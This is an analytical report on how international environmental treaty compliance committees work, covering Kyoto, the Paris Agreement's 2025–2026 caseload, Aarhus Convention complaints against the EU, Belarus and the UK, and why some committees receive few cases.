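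Withdrawal takes effect after a year, so Canada stopped being a Party on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year budget period ended. The target applied to total emissions over the whole period, and the final count, including any units a country had bought, took place after it ended. The enforcement branch therefore never had a case about Canada's target.

Canada probably did not withdraw because it feared the 1.3 deduction. It had already refused to take a target for the second period, so it had no future budget to lose, and the penalty would have been weak even if it had stayed. Withdrawing meant that the penalty could not be applied at all, and it let Canada avoid a formal declaration of breach and the pressure to buy units.

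### Did everyone else comply?

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found from the final figures that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets once trading was counted. Nine of them emitted more than their budgets and covered the difference with units from elsewhere. Canada was not among the 36, and neither was the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

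The result is sound as accounting, but it is weaker evidence that the enforcement system worked. Together the 36 countries beat their joint target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and the study attributes 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus units of former communist countries. These countries' budgets were based on their emissions before their economies collapsed, so they would have had most of these units to spare without any climate policy. With so many units on the market, a country that was over its budget could cheaply buy enough to comply.

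Leaving out the United States and Canada makes the record look somewhat better. The study estimates that their participation would have cut the joint surplus by about 1 billion tonnes a year, and that the group as a whole would still have met its target. The surplus would have offset Canada's excess emissions in the group total, but Canada could have used it to comply only by buying the units.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had predicted something close to this pattern, in which countries complied when it took little effort and one failed when it took much more. The enforcement branch's reporting cases were arguably still important because of the trading rules. A unit is worth something only if the seller's inventory is reliable, and the branch did get several governments to improve theirs. That was an achievement, though a much smaller one than making countries cut their emissions.

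### Closing down

The committee ran out of work in September 2025. The enforcement branch had closed its last case, which concerned Liechtenstein, and the facilitative branch had finished analysing the remaining review reports. According to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025), the full committee saw no need to schedule further meetings because there was no third budget period, although its officers can still call one. The Paris committee, its successor in practice, arranged to hear from the facilitative branch's members about how they had analysed countries' reports.

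The Kyoto committee also recommended that the Parties consider its own future. In decision 6/CMP.20 of November 2025, the Parties thanked the committee for twenty years of work and postponed the question for a year. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026) also records their decision to shut down the transaction log on 31 March 2026, less than seven months after Liechtenstein used it to retire its units. The committee's report was on the agenda again at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya in November 2026.

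## What can the Paris Agreement's committee do, and what has it done?

The Paris Agreement has no counterpart to Kyoto's enforcement branch. Article 15 requires its committee to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the detailed 2018 rules (decision 20/CMA.1) forbid it to impose penalties or sanctions. The committee's first cases concerned the Holy See and Iceland. Two years later, it opened 208 cases at a single meeting, mostly because governments had missed the deadline for new climate plans.

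### Three routes to a case

A Party can refer itself to the committee over any provision of the Agreement. Under the UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*, the committee first checks that the submission contains enough information and concerns the Party's own conduct. Parties cannot file complaints about one another under these rules. Self-referral covers more provisions than the other routes, but the committee's reports from September 2024 to July 2026 record no self-referrals.

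All 208 cases came through the automatic route in paragraph 22(a), which needs neither a complaint nor the Party's consent. The committee must open a case when a Party has no current climate plan (formally, a "nationally determined contribution"), has not filed a new one when due, or has not submitted a mandatory transparency report. These reports are due every two years and cover emissions, progress on the plan and, for developed countries, support given to others. The committee must also open a case when a Party does not attend a session where other Parties ask about its progress, or when a developed country does not send its forecast of climate finance, which is also due every two years.

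Paragraph 22(b) covers Parties whose transparency reports have "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting guidelines. The committee can take up a case only with the Party's consent, and it must work from the recommendations of the technical experts who reviewed the report. It has not yet agreed on what "significant and persistent inconsistencies" means. In early 2026 its members each studied some of the 24 expert reviews then available and concluded that they needed a training session and a set of criteria. They held the session in June. In July, with 43 reviews to consider, they still had no criteria, according to the UNFCCC.

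Part of the problem is that Parties have filed only one report, so it is hard to call an error persistent. The second reports are not due until 31 December 2026. The need for consent may be a more lasting obstacle, since the committee can discuss a government's poor data only if that government agrees. Under Kyoto, the expert reviewers' questions went to the enforcement branch whether or not the country agreed.

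Once a case is open, the committee can use the measures in paragraph 30: dialogue, help in dealing with the treaty's finance, technology and training bodies, recommendations, an action plan and findings of fact. It may send its recommendations to those bodies only if the Party agrees, and it helps write an action plan only on request. The list is open-ended, because it sets out what appropriate measures "may include". Findings of fact are the only measure listed that needs no cooperation from the Party, but they can cover only the omissions in paragraph 22(a). The committee must send the Party its draft findings and recommendations and take account of the reply.

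### Checking that a plan exists

Paragraph 23 bars the committee from considering the content of the documents it checks for under paragraph 22(a), so it can find that a government has no climate plan but not that a plan is too weak. New Zealand filed its plan by the February 2025 deadline. A climate expert there called it "shockingly unambitious", according to Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, but the committee had no ground for a case. The European Union was late, so the committee opened a case regardless of what the EU's plan would contain.

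The committee also cannot open a case over a country's missed target. The Agreement obliges each Party to pursue measures aimed at achieving its plan but does not make the target itself binding. A government could refer itself to the committee for failing to take such measures, though it would have little reason to.

It is not always obvious whether a requirement concerns a plan's existence or its content. The Agreement calls for "successive" plans, and the committee's members disagreed about what that means. Some thought a new plan must run past the old one's end date, while others thought it could go further in some other way. Plans must also draw on the global stocktake, a five-yearly assessment of collective progress. The committee made this a test of whether a new plan is later than the first stocktake's outcome of December 2023, while whether the government paid any attention to the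 stocktake is a question of content.

Similarly, a Party counts as having "maintained" a plan if the public registry contains one whose time frame covers the date of the committee's meeting. One Party failed this test in March 2026, and the committee opened a case, which it closed in July after the Party filed a new plan.

The committee treats a filed plan as sufficient, so a Party can pass every check while its plan does little for the climate. The UN's October 2025 synthesis of new plans covered 64 countries. According to World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2025), these countries' pledges would cut emissions by about 17 per cent from 2019 levels, far short of what limiting warming to 1.5°C requires.

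### The caseload of 2025

By the end of the committee's meeting on 4 April 2025, only 24 of the Agreement's 195 Parties had filed a new plan, and the committee opened cases on the other 171. It also opened cases on 37 Parties whose transparency reports were missing or incomplete. Thirty of them had not submitted an emissions inventory, 33 had not supplied the information needed to track progress on their plans, and two developed countries had not reported the support they gave to others, according to the UNFCCC.

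UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) counts these as 208 cases in total. Some accounts treat the cases as countries. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), an analysis by an American climate policy group, refers to 208 Parties, 13 more than the Agreement had. All but 24 Parties were already on the list for missing plans, so at least 13 of the 37 must have been on both lists.

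| Date of count | Parties without a new plan | Parties that filed since the previous count | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | – | – |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 33 | 3.0 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 75 | 3.0 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 18 November 2026 | 27 | 18 | 1.0 |

The last row is less certain than the others because its count of 167 plans comes from a draft, the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), from the November 2026 climate summit. The row subtracts those plans from the 194 Parties left in the Agreement after the United States withdrew in January 2026. The summit ended without a deal, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Disappointing’: Delegates react after COP31 climate talks end without deal* (2026). The number of Parties with missing transparency reports also fell, from 37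 in April 2025 to 14 in July 2026.

The committee notified each Party and asked for an explanation by 22 September 2025, giving more time to those that requested it. It first received 23 replies about plans. By early October, replies on behalf of 63 Parties had followed, but more than 45 Parties had still sent nothing.

Governments now described long national approval procedures and delays in hiring and procurement, in addition to the shortages of staff, money and data in the first replies. Some said the institutions that were supposed to help them had responded late or not at all, or had changed their rules. Others cited "armed conflict, illegal occupation, genocide". The committee published the reasons as a list without country names, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rich government cited a lack of money.

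Four Parties consulted with the committee at its meeting from 29 September to 2 October 2025. The consultations took place online because the committee had no money for in-person meetings. Representatives of the treaty's finance, technology and training bodies joined the call if a Party wanted them to. All four Parties confirmed when they intended to file. Some said they had received support, and others said it was not enough.

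By March 2026 one of the four Parties consulted had filed its plan, according to PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026). Another Party had asked for a consultation but did not confirm attendance. In July the committee held a first online exchange with one more Party and was still seeking ways to help the remaining three from the first round. Of the 130 Parties without a plan, 75 filed one over the same months. The rate was lower among the four that had consultations, but four is a very small number, and Parties that ask for help probably have harder problems than those that don't.

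The committee also produced a guide to resources for preparing plans and reports. It asked the secretariat to start mapping these resources in July 2025, reviewed drafts in March and July 2026, and had a final version later that July. By then, 126 of the 171 Parties had filed their plans. The guide may be more useful for the next round of plans, due in February 2030, and the committee intends to keep it up to date.

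### Whether to name the silent governments

The number of Parties that had never answered the committee fell to 28 in March 2026 and 12 in July. At the March meeting, members discussed naming any Party that was still missing a document and had not replied by July. They disagreed and postponed the decision, then disagreed again in July.

The committee's 2023 annual report named the two governments that had received its first warnings, although Christina Voigt, the co-chair, would not identify them to Climate Home News that year. The 2025 report gave only totals for its much larger caseload.

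The committee's reports mention "divergent views" on naming but don't record the arguments. Members who oppose naming can call it a punishment, which the rules forbid. Members who favour it can point out that the rules also require the committee to be transparent and leave the list of measures open-ended. The duty to protect confidential information would do little to help a silent government, because that government has not told the committee anything.

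Anyone can see in the public registry which Parties have no new plan. Naming the twelve Parties would add only that they had not answered repeated letters. That might embarrass a foreign ministry, but a government at war may have had nobody to reply. If the committee voted on whether to name them, four of its twelve members could block a three-quarters majority.

The committee planned to consult the twelve Parties at its meeting of 1–4 September 2026 and then, depending on their responses, discuss whether to name them in its annual report. The meeting's agenda included both the consultations and the annual report (PAICC, 2026). The Parties to the Agreement will have another chance to settle the question when they review the committee's rules. They first scheduled that review for 2024, and the committee's recommendations are now due in November 2027.

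### Did the letters work?

In March 2026 Christine Adam, the secretariat's principal legal adviser, credited the committee with "driving the resolution" of 50 cases in 2025. This matches the committee's records, in which 41 Parties filed plans and nine filed transparency reports between April and early October. C2ES goes further and concludes that the committee "has increased compliance significantly". It counts 106 new plans from Parties with cases, although the committee's figures give 126.

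These totals show that governments filed after receiving letters, but many had planned to file anyway. On 6 February 2025, two months before the committee opened the cases, UN climate chief Simon Stiell said that the "vast majority" of countries had indicated they would submit plans that year. According to Carbon Brief, Stiell wanted the plans by September so that the secretariat could include them in the synthesis report. In early September he also sent a letter to governments with overdue plans, according to AFP's *UN pushes nations to submit overdue climate plans* (2025).

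Filing followed this calendar fairly closely. Only eight Parties filed in the fifteen weeks after the April meeting, when the committee's letters were new. The pace rose sixfold between July and October, which included the synthesis report's cut-off date of 30 September. The committee's deadline for replies fell eight days before the cut-off, so we can't tell from the timing alone which deadline prompted the filings. Some governments may also have started work because of the committee's letter and needed several months to finish.

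The COP30 climate summit in Brazil took place in November 2025, during the next period. The total of 75 Parties for those months also overstates the number of separate decisions, because the European Union files one plan for itself and its 27 members. That plan, submitted just before the summit, accounted for 28 of the 75. EU officials had blamed the delay on the bloc's slow legislative process, which a letter from the committee was unlikely to speed up.

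Summits alone seem to prompt Parties to file plans. An earlier version of the COP31 draft listed a total of 163 plans on 9 November 2026, according to the COP31 Presidency. Four more Parties filed in the next nine days, compared with 14 in the four months before 9 November.

Countries that got letters about their transparency reports can be roughly compared with countries that did not. The least developed countries and small island states may file these reports at their discretion, so the committee did not open cases when they did not file. In April 2025, 61 of the 75 Parties in this group had not filed. By July 2026, 14 of those 61 (23 per cent) had filed. Of the 37 Parties with cases, 23 (62 per cent) had supplied everything they owed.

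The gap is large, but the Parties with cases had a legal duty to report and were generally richer, so they might well have filed at a higher rate without any letters. The timing was also similar in both groups. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 13 of the 23 and nine of the 14 filed, which suggests that something other than the committee's letters encouraged both.

There is better evidence that the committee got governments to reply. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it received one answer about a plan and two about transparency reports. In March it decided to write individually to the 28 silent Parties. By July it had received 16 answers about plans and three about reports. The individual letters probably helped, because a summit or a synthesis report gives a government no obvious reason to answer a committee's letter. It is less clear whether those answers led to plans, since only ten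 Parties filed one in that period.

In 2025 the committee opened all 171 cases at the same meeting, which left no late Parties to compare them with. The committee sent no warnings in the previous round of plans, in 2020 and 2021, but that round is a poor comparison because the pandemic disrupted it and governments were working to different deadlines. In 2030 the committee could get a clearer answer about whether letters prompt Parties to file by sending its first letters in random order over several months and comparing filing rates between Parties that had received one and Parties still waiting. Every late Party would still get a letter.

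## What changes when members of the public can bring complaints, as under the Aarhus Convention?

Almost anyone can open a case under the Aarhus Convention, whereas nobody outside the treaty system can open one before the Paris committee. Governments adopted the Convention in 1998 through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It gives people the right to request environmental information from public authorities, to take part in decisions such as whether to permit a power station, and to go to court if an authority denies them these rights or breaks environmental law. A person or group who thinks a Party has failed to respect these rights can file a complaint, known as a communication from the public, with the Convention's compliance committee.

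The Aarhus Convention's obligations suit public complaints because governments owe them directly to people, and the people concerned usually hold the evidence. In one of the first cases, the Kazakh group Green Salvation had asked the state nuclear company for a feasibility study on importing radioactive waste. The group knew what it had requested, how long it had waited and that a court had refused to hear its case. In another, a residents' association had lost a challenge to the expansion of Belfast City Airport and held a bill for £39,454 in the other side's legal costs. By contrast, few residents of Saint Vincent could have known that their country had exceeded its HFC limit. In a foreword to UNECE's *Aarhus Convention Implementation Guide*, Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, called the convention's compliance committee "a unique body inspired by human rights treaty mechanisms".

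Complainants have a harder time when the case depends on secret information. The Convention lets governments withhold some information about international relations, national defence or public security. Someone refused a document on these grounds can prove the refusal but, without seeing the document, can't easily show that the government should have released it.

### From complaint to endorsement

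The Parties set up the committee in October 2002, and its rules are in UNECE's *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004). It now has nine members, who serve as individuals. A complaint must be in writing and include supporting information. The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the Convention or the committee's rules. Complainants who fear persecution can ask the committee to keep their identity secret, even from the government concerned. In 2009 a confidential complainant submitted a complaint about a hydropower project in Belarus.

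The committee also considers whether the complainant could have used a domestic remedy, such as an appeal to a court. It can disregard a remedy that takes unreasonably long or obviously would not solve the problem. This flexibility matters because many complaints are about the courts themselves. For example, it would make little sense to require people to pay for a lawsuit before they can complain that lawsuits cost too much.

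The committee sends any complaint it accepts to the government concerned, which has five months to reply in writing. The committee may then hold a hearing. The complainant and the government can both take part in its discussions, but not in drafting or adopting its findings. The committee sends them both the draft and takes account of their comments before adopting the final version.

The committee can make recommendations straight away if the government agrees. The Netherlands agreed in a case about extending the life of the Borssele nuclear plant. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, did not agree in a case about a Lithuanian landfill, so the committee made no recommendations.

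Findings of a breach otherwise go to the Meeting of the Parties, which takes place every four years and decides whether to endorse them. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), endorsement turns a finding into an official interpretation of the Convention that binds all the Parties. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg say, more cautiously, that an endorsed finding records the Parties' consensus on what the treaty means. On either view, a finding against one government can affect all the others, so they have a reason to care about cases that don't involve them.

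The Parties normally decide by consensus, but if that fails, they can adopt a decision by three-quarters of the votes cast. The EU's member states hold 27 of the 48 votes, enough to block a decision together but not to pass one alone. Once the Parties endorse the committee's findings, the government concerned may have to submit an action plan and progress reports, which the committee assesses before the next Meeting.

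### Findings, delays and repairs

The committee numbers complaints in sequence and had reached number 186 by 2021. It had adopted more than 90 findings on them by March 2025, according to Bechtel's *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (2025). Bechtel, a lawyer at ClientEarth, an environmental law group that has brought several cases, considers this arguably the most effective compliance mechanism of any environmental treaty.

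It is harder to say how often the committee finds a breach. The fullest survey, *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026), leaves out findings that only repeated earlier interpretations, so counting its cases would not give a reliable rate. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (2020), a study of complaints about access to courts, lists 13 cases in which the committee found that the government had complied.

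Cases now take much longer. The complaints from 2004 to 2006 in Schneider and Andrusevych's collection led to findings within about three years. Many of those filed in 2013 and 2014 took between three and eight years. In early 2025 the committee was finishing complaints from 2015 to 2017. Its members are unpaid and had two full-time staff, while more people had learned that they could complain.

Governments have a mixed record of correcting breaches. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* examined what they did after the committee's rulings of 2004–2012 on access to courts. They had made some progress towards compliance in fewer than 41 per cent of cases and none in 59 per cent. These figures cover only one of the three rights, and breaches of it are probably the hardest to fix, since a government may have to change who can sue and who pays. The figures also predate some reforms, including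 the EU's in 2021.

The study concludes that whether a government complied typically depended more on how the ruling fitted its domestic circumstances than on the committee's legal status. In 2012, for example, the committee found that environmental groups in Bulgaria could not properly challenge land-use plans in court. The Parties issued a caution in 2017. In 2025 Bulgaria still maintained that the Convention did not require it to change this, and a draft decision in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States* proposed keeping the caution.

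Other governments did change their laws. Bechtel credits the committee's findings with widening German environmental groups' rights to sue public authorities, improving public participation in Czech environmental assessments and limiting legal costs in the UK. But the UK's costs rules for nuisance claims, which people can use against polluting neighbours, still did not satisfy the Parties in 2021, six years after the committee's finding.

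### The EU's courts: a complaint from 2008

In 2008 ClientEarth complained that environmental groups could hardly ever challenge the EU's decisions in its own courts. Under the Plaumann test, which dates from a 1963 judgment, people challenging a decision addressed to someone else must show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. Pollution usually affects many people in much the same way, so a group acting for the environment almost always fails the test.

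The EU had another route, internal review, in which a group asks an EU institution to reconsider its own decision. But internal review covered only decisions about particular cases and left out most general rules.

The committee split its findings into two parts. In April 2011 it criticised the courts' approach but did not find a breach. It then looked more closely at the courts' later judgments and the rules on internal review, and on 17 March 2017 it found that the EU was not complying.

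The finding came before the Meeting of the Parties in Budva, Montenegro, that September. The EU was unwilling to endorse it, and the Parties postponed the decision until 2021. They had never postponed a finding before, according to *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel, 2021).

The EU changed its law shortly before the next Meeting, after its negotiators agreed on 12 July 2021 to open internal review to many more kinds of decision. In October the Parties endorsed the finding, accepted that the EU had done everything necessary and closed the case, according to the Council of the European Union's *Aarhus Convention and PRTR Protocol* (2021). That was 13 years after the complaint and more than four years after the finding of a breach.

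The new law still left out state aid, meaning the Commission's decisions on whether governments may subsidise companies. The committee had found in March 2021 that the public must be able to challenge such decisions when they break EU environmental law. The European Parliament agreed to include them, but the member states did not. The EU asked the other Parties to postpone their decision on this finding too, and they did so despite strong objections from Norway and Switzerland. In May 2025 the Commission created a separate review procedure for state aid. The committee considered it sufficient, and the Parties have since endorsed the finding.

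The committee's influence is easier to see here than in the Paris cases. Its recommendations described the legal changes it wanted, and the Council of the European Union presented the 2021 amendment as bringing EU law into line with the Convention. But the EU also controlled the timing. In both cases it avoided endorsement until it had a new law to show, and the complainants still had no remedy in the meantime.

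### Belarus: from harassment to withdrawal

The Convention also forbids governments from penalising, persecuting or harassing people for using their rights. In 2014 the Belarusian environmental group Ecohome complained about the treatment of activists who opposed the Ostrovets nuclear power plant. The authorities had detained activists unlawfully, searched them, seized their leaflets and other materials, and banned some people from entering the country. In June 2017 the committee found that Belarus had breached the Convention. Belarus made no significant progress over the next four years, according to the Czech environmental group Arnika.

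In July 2021 the Belarusian justice ministry asked Ecohome to prove its legal address and provide a list of members. Ecohome sent more than 1,000 pages, but the ministry said this was not enough and asked the Supreme Court to dissolve the group. The court did so on 31 August. Ecohome still had cases before the committee, which treated the dissolution as another act of persecution. Belarus was closing many independent organisations at the time, so it is hard to know how much the complaints contributed to the decision.

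At the Meeting of the Parties that October, a draft decision proposed suspending Belarus's special rights and privileges under the treaty unless it restored Ecohome's registration by 1 December. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, reports in *MoP-7 Geneva wrap-up/ Aarhus Convention Series* (2021) that Belarus refused to commit to this and had the support of Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. After three days of negotiations, the Parties held their first formal vote on a compliance decision and adopted it by 37 votes to 4, with one abstention.

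Belarus did not restore the group, and the suspension took effect on 1 February 2022. Belarus could no longer sit on the treaty's steering body, chair its other bodies or host its meetings, according to Motolko.help's *Belarus was deprived of rights under the international environmental convention*. A government that had already tolerated international criticism over its treatment of activists could easily do without these privileges.

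On 18 July 2022 President Lukashenko signed a decree to leave the Convention, with withdrawal due to take effect on 24 October, according to UN News' *Belarus*. The government said the treaty's governing bodies had shown it a "biased and discriminatory attitude", BelTA's *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* reported. Belarus left after a penalty that did little more than embarrass it, whereas Canada had left the Kyoto Protocol to avoid a costly target. The withdrawal also meant Belarusians could not use the committee to challenge anything their government did afterwards.

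The committee had been too slow to protect Ecohome, because its procedure gives governments months just to reply. At the same Meeting in 2021, the Parties created a faster way for people facing harassment to complain. A special rapporteur, Michel Forst, has handled these complaints since 2022. He can write to governments, publicise a case or issue a protection measure that requires the government to stop the harassment.

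### The November 2025 dispute

The next Meeting, in Geneva in November 2025, nearly postponed a batch of findings. The most contentious came from a 2017 complaint by Friends of the Earth. The UK government had prepared the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill, which adapted British law for Brexit, without formally consulting the public. The committee found that the UK should have had rules for consulting the public before the government introduced a bill that might affect the environment.

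The UK argued that the Convention does not extend to Acts of Parliament. The argument had merit, because the Convention's definition of a public authority excludes bodies acting in a legislative capacity, and the committee had relied on that exclusion in the EU case in 2011. But the Convention also requires Parties to try to involve the public while authorities prepare generally binding rules. Ministers drafting a bill fall between these two provisions, and the committee decided that the duty to consult applied to them.

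On 30 October the UK environment department rejected any recommendation that would undermine the principle that courts do not interfere in the preparation of bills for Parliament. Its concern had some basis, since No5, a barristers' chambers, thinks the finding could lead to complaints in the courts. At the Meeting, the UK warned of "constitutional upheaval".

The EU and its member states objected mainly to the timing, saying the findings were too long, complex and numerous to assess before the Meeting. Their draft position would have held back findings that the Parties had received less than nine or twelve months earlier (the cut-off was still undecided). It would have delayed or trimmed decisions on eight countries, including Bulgaria, Poland, Spain and the UK.

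Accounts differ on how long the delay would have been. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) refers to an extraordinary Meeting in 2026. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, who strongly criticised the proposal, say the delay would have lasted until the next ordinary Meeting in 2029. The EU's earlier draft mentioned both an extraordinary Meeting in about two years and the next Meeting.

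The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the governments, "We have played by your rules." Another member, the former EU court adviser Eleanor Sharpston, said the same timetable had applied to the previous six Meetings and that the Parties could change the rules for the future but not retroactively. Environmental groups had already asked for a different solution to the workload. In March, Bechtel had called for more money for the secretariat and for the Parties to endorse all the findings.

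The governments had some basis for complaining about time. According to the Council, the committee had adopted the Withdrawal Bill finding only in October, so the Parties had a few weeks to consider an interpretation that could affect how they all prepare legislation. But a cut-off of nine or twelve months would have been hard on complainants who had already waited eight years, because missing it could mean waiting for another Meeting. A fixed deadline for future findings would give governments time to read them, but it would add to the delay without more staff or more frequent Meetings.

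The EU eventually backed down, and the Parties postponed only the decision on the UK. They also agreed to review how the procedure works. The UK separately reserved its position on any new interpretation in the other countries' cases. This reservation may matter more than the postponement, because an endorsed finding carries weight as an interpretation that all the Parties share, and the UK had said in advance that it might not agree.

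### Short of money in 2026

The treaty depends on voluntary contributions. At the November Meeting, the secretariat had only about US$20,000 available for 2026 and warned that it might have to stop some services, starting with the rapid response work for activists. The Parties still followed an EU proposal to keep contributions voluntary. The following June, the EU and its member states urged governments to pay what they owed and make longer-term commitments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

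The committee held its February and June 2026 meetings online. Its chair also proposed that it do less to follow up on past decisions, which would leave more time for new complaints. But many governments had made no progress even with the committee checking on them, and less follow-up would make it easier for them to do nothing.

Cases can also reach the committee through referrals from Forst, the special rapporteur who works to protect activists. In June the EU asked for clearer admissibility rules so that the committee could dismiss referrals that were not urgent enough.

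A working group discussed plans for the review of the procedure at its meeting on 24–26 June. The treaty's steering body proposed a survey of governments and others who had dealt with the committee, followed by discussions at later meetings. The EU wanted the survey to cover the role of national courts and the EU's top court in interpreting the Convention, and how early governments could get involved in draft decisions on general compliance issues. The EU and the UK also asked that the review be allowed to lead to changes in Decision I/7, the 2002 decision that created the procedure.

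The EU and its member states said they strongly supported an independent committee. Some of their requests are compatible with independence, such as more time to read findings and better information about what each stage costs. Giving governments more influence over draft decisions would be riskier, because the complaints are about governments. The EU wants any proposed changes ready for the next ordinary Meeting of the Parties, due in 2029.

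## Who can start a case, and why do some committees receive so few?

By 2021, members of the public had filed 186 complaints with the Aarhus committee. The committee of the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on shipping hazardous waste between countries, first met in October 2003 and had received no cases by mid-2008. Who may start a case and what they gain from it explain much of the difference.

The table counts cases by trigger. A dash means that the treaty's rules have no such trigger.

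| Treaty | The Party itself | Another Party | Secretariat | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Several | 0 | Most cases | – |
| Kyoto Protocol | 0 by mid-2017 | 1, against 15 countries | – | Expert reviewers: 12 |
| Paris Agreement | 0 from September 2024 to July 2026 | – | – | Missing document: 208 in April 2025 |
| Aarhus Convention | Few or none | At least 2 | Few or none | Public: 186 by 2021 |
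| Basel Convention | 2 | 0 | 18 | – |
| Rotterdam Convention | 0 | 0 | – | Committee itself: 1 |
| Cartagena Protocol | 0 in its first decade | 0 in its first decade | – | Missing or worrying national reports, since 2010 |
| Espoo Convention | Few or none | At least 5 | – | Committee itself: several |
| Air-pollution convention | At least 5 | 0 | Most later cases | – |

The Basel figures come from a list of current cases the Basel Convention's secretariat drew up around 2020, so they leave out some older cases. The Rotterdam figures are from the Rotterdam Convention's *Specific submissions activities*, and the one Rotterdam case concerned Barbados. The cases involve very different amounts of work. A Paris case may consist of one unanswered letter, while a case under the Espoo Convention can last more than a decade.

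### Reporting yourself

A government has little reason to report its own breach unless doing so brings it money or avoids something worse. Russia had both motives in 1995, since it needed aid and the other Parties would soon see it miss a deadline.

The Parties to the Basel Convention later ran something close to a test of whether money motivates governments to refer themselves. In 2011 they set up a programme to help governments write the national laws that the treaty requires, and only a Party that referred itself could join, according to decision BC-10/11. By November 2022 the Central African Republic and Togo had open self-referrals about their lack of such laws, as Chemycal, a news service on chemicals regulation, reported. They were only two of about 190 Parties, but hardly any others had referred themselves over any issue.

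Encouragement without a specific reward was less effective. The same 2011 decision named 15 countries that had not told the secretariat which office to contact about waste shipments, and urged them to refer themselves to the committee if they could not fix this. At least five of the 15 (Cabo Verde, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Libya and Turkmenistan) came before the committee because the secretariat referred them.

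Rich countries sometimes report themselves even when they get no money for doing so. The best examples come from the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, a UNECE treaty covering Europe and North America. Norway had promised to cut its emissions of volatile organic compounds, the vapours that help form smog, by 30 per cent by 1999. Vapour escaping as tankers loaded crude oil offshore made that impossible, and in 2001 Norway referred itself to the treaty's implementation committee. Its emissions figures were already public and the secretariat could have referred the case anyway, but by going first Norway could present the breach as a technical problem that it had a plan to fix.

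### Accusing a neighbour

Governments almost never use their right to complain about each other. A government that accuses another risks being accused in return, and the accusation can spoil relations on matters that its foreign ministry cares about more. In a dispute over ozone or climate, the accuser would also face these consequences alone, as it would in a lawsuit.

The Espoo Convention of 1991 is different because it deals with harm that crosses a particular border. A country planning a project that could damage a neighbour's environment must notify the neighbour, assess the damage and consult. In May 2004 Ukraine began dredging a shipping canal through the Bystroe arm of the Danube delta, close to Romania and inside a protected wetland. Romania complained to the Espoo committee that month.

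Ukraine denied that the canal would cause significant harm in Romania, and without such harm it had no duty to consult. The committee put the case aside while a commission of scientists examined whether such harm was likely, the first such inquiry under the treaty. In July 2006 the commission concluded that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. Romania complained again in January 2007. The committee found a breach, and the Parties issued a caution to Ukraine in May 2008. The Parties were still discussing the canal in 2020, sixteen years after the first complaint.

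Romania had an unusually strong reason to complain, because the damage would fall on its own side of the delta. It also had less goodwill to lose than most accusers, since it took Ukraine to the International Court of Justice over their maritime border in September 2004. The other Espoo complaints follow a similar pattern, and nearly all were between countries already on bad terms. Ukraine complained about Romania's own works in the delta. Azerbaijan objected to a nuclear plant that Armenia was planning, and Armenia complained about Azerbaijan in turn. Lithuania objected to the Ostrovets nuclear plant in Belarus, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius.

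South Africa's 2006 complaint under Kyoto fits less well, because late climate reports did South Africa no particular harm. But it was acting for a bloc of more than 130 countries, which spread the diplomatic risk, and it accused 15 governments at once.

Concentrated harm alone does not lead countries to file complaints, as the Basel Convention shows. A country that receives an illegal waste shipment knows what arrived and usually where it came from, yet no Basel Party has ever filed a complaint about another. In 2013 and 2014, a Canadian company shipped about 100 containers of supposedly recyclable plastic to the Philippines, many of them full of household rubbish. The Philippines protested for years and recalled its ambassador in May 2019. Canada took back the remaining containers within weeks. The Philippines wanted the rubbish removed, and direct pressure on Canada was more useful for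 that than a committee that could only advise.

### Cases that no government starts

Secretariats can see most breaches of reporting duties because they receive the reports. But they work for every Party, depend on the Parties for their budgets, and need officials in each capital to answer their letters. If a secretariat seems to single out certain Parties, officials may stop replying, and some governments resent the idea of being accused by staff who work for them.

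Treaty rules are designed to limit this risk. The Basel secretariat must spend three months trying to settle a matter with a Party before it can refer that Party. The ozone secretariat compares each country's figures with a fixed limit, so its letters involve little judgement. The Paris rules go further and require a case whenever certain documents are missing, so nobody has to decide whether to accuse a Party.

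An automatic trigger of this kind works only if the document is always due. In 2011 the Parties to the Basel Convention widened the secretariat's trigger to cover several other duties, including reporting additions to a national definition of hazardous waste and reporting import bans. By 2018 the secretariat had not used the trigger for either of these two duties. A country that sends nothing may have had nothing to report, and the secretariat cannot tell whether it did. In 2019 the Parties agreed in decision BC-14/15 that it made no sense to keep the trigger for these duties.

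Expert reviewers have more information, since they read the reports themselves and can question officials. All of the Kyoto enforcement branch's cases came from them. Reviewers also risk less than a secretariat does, because they work in teams, for a short time, and apply a technical standard. But they see only the reports and countries they are sent to review.

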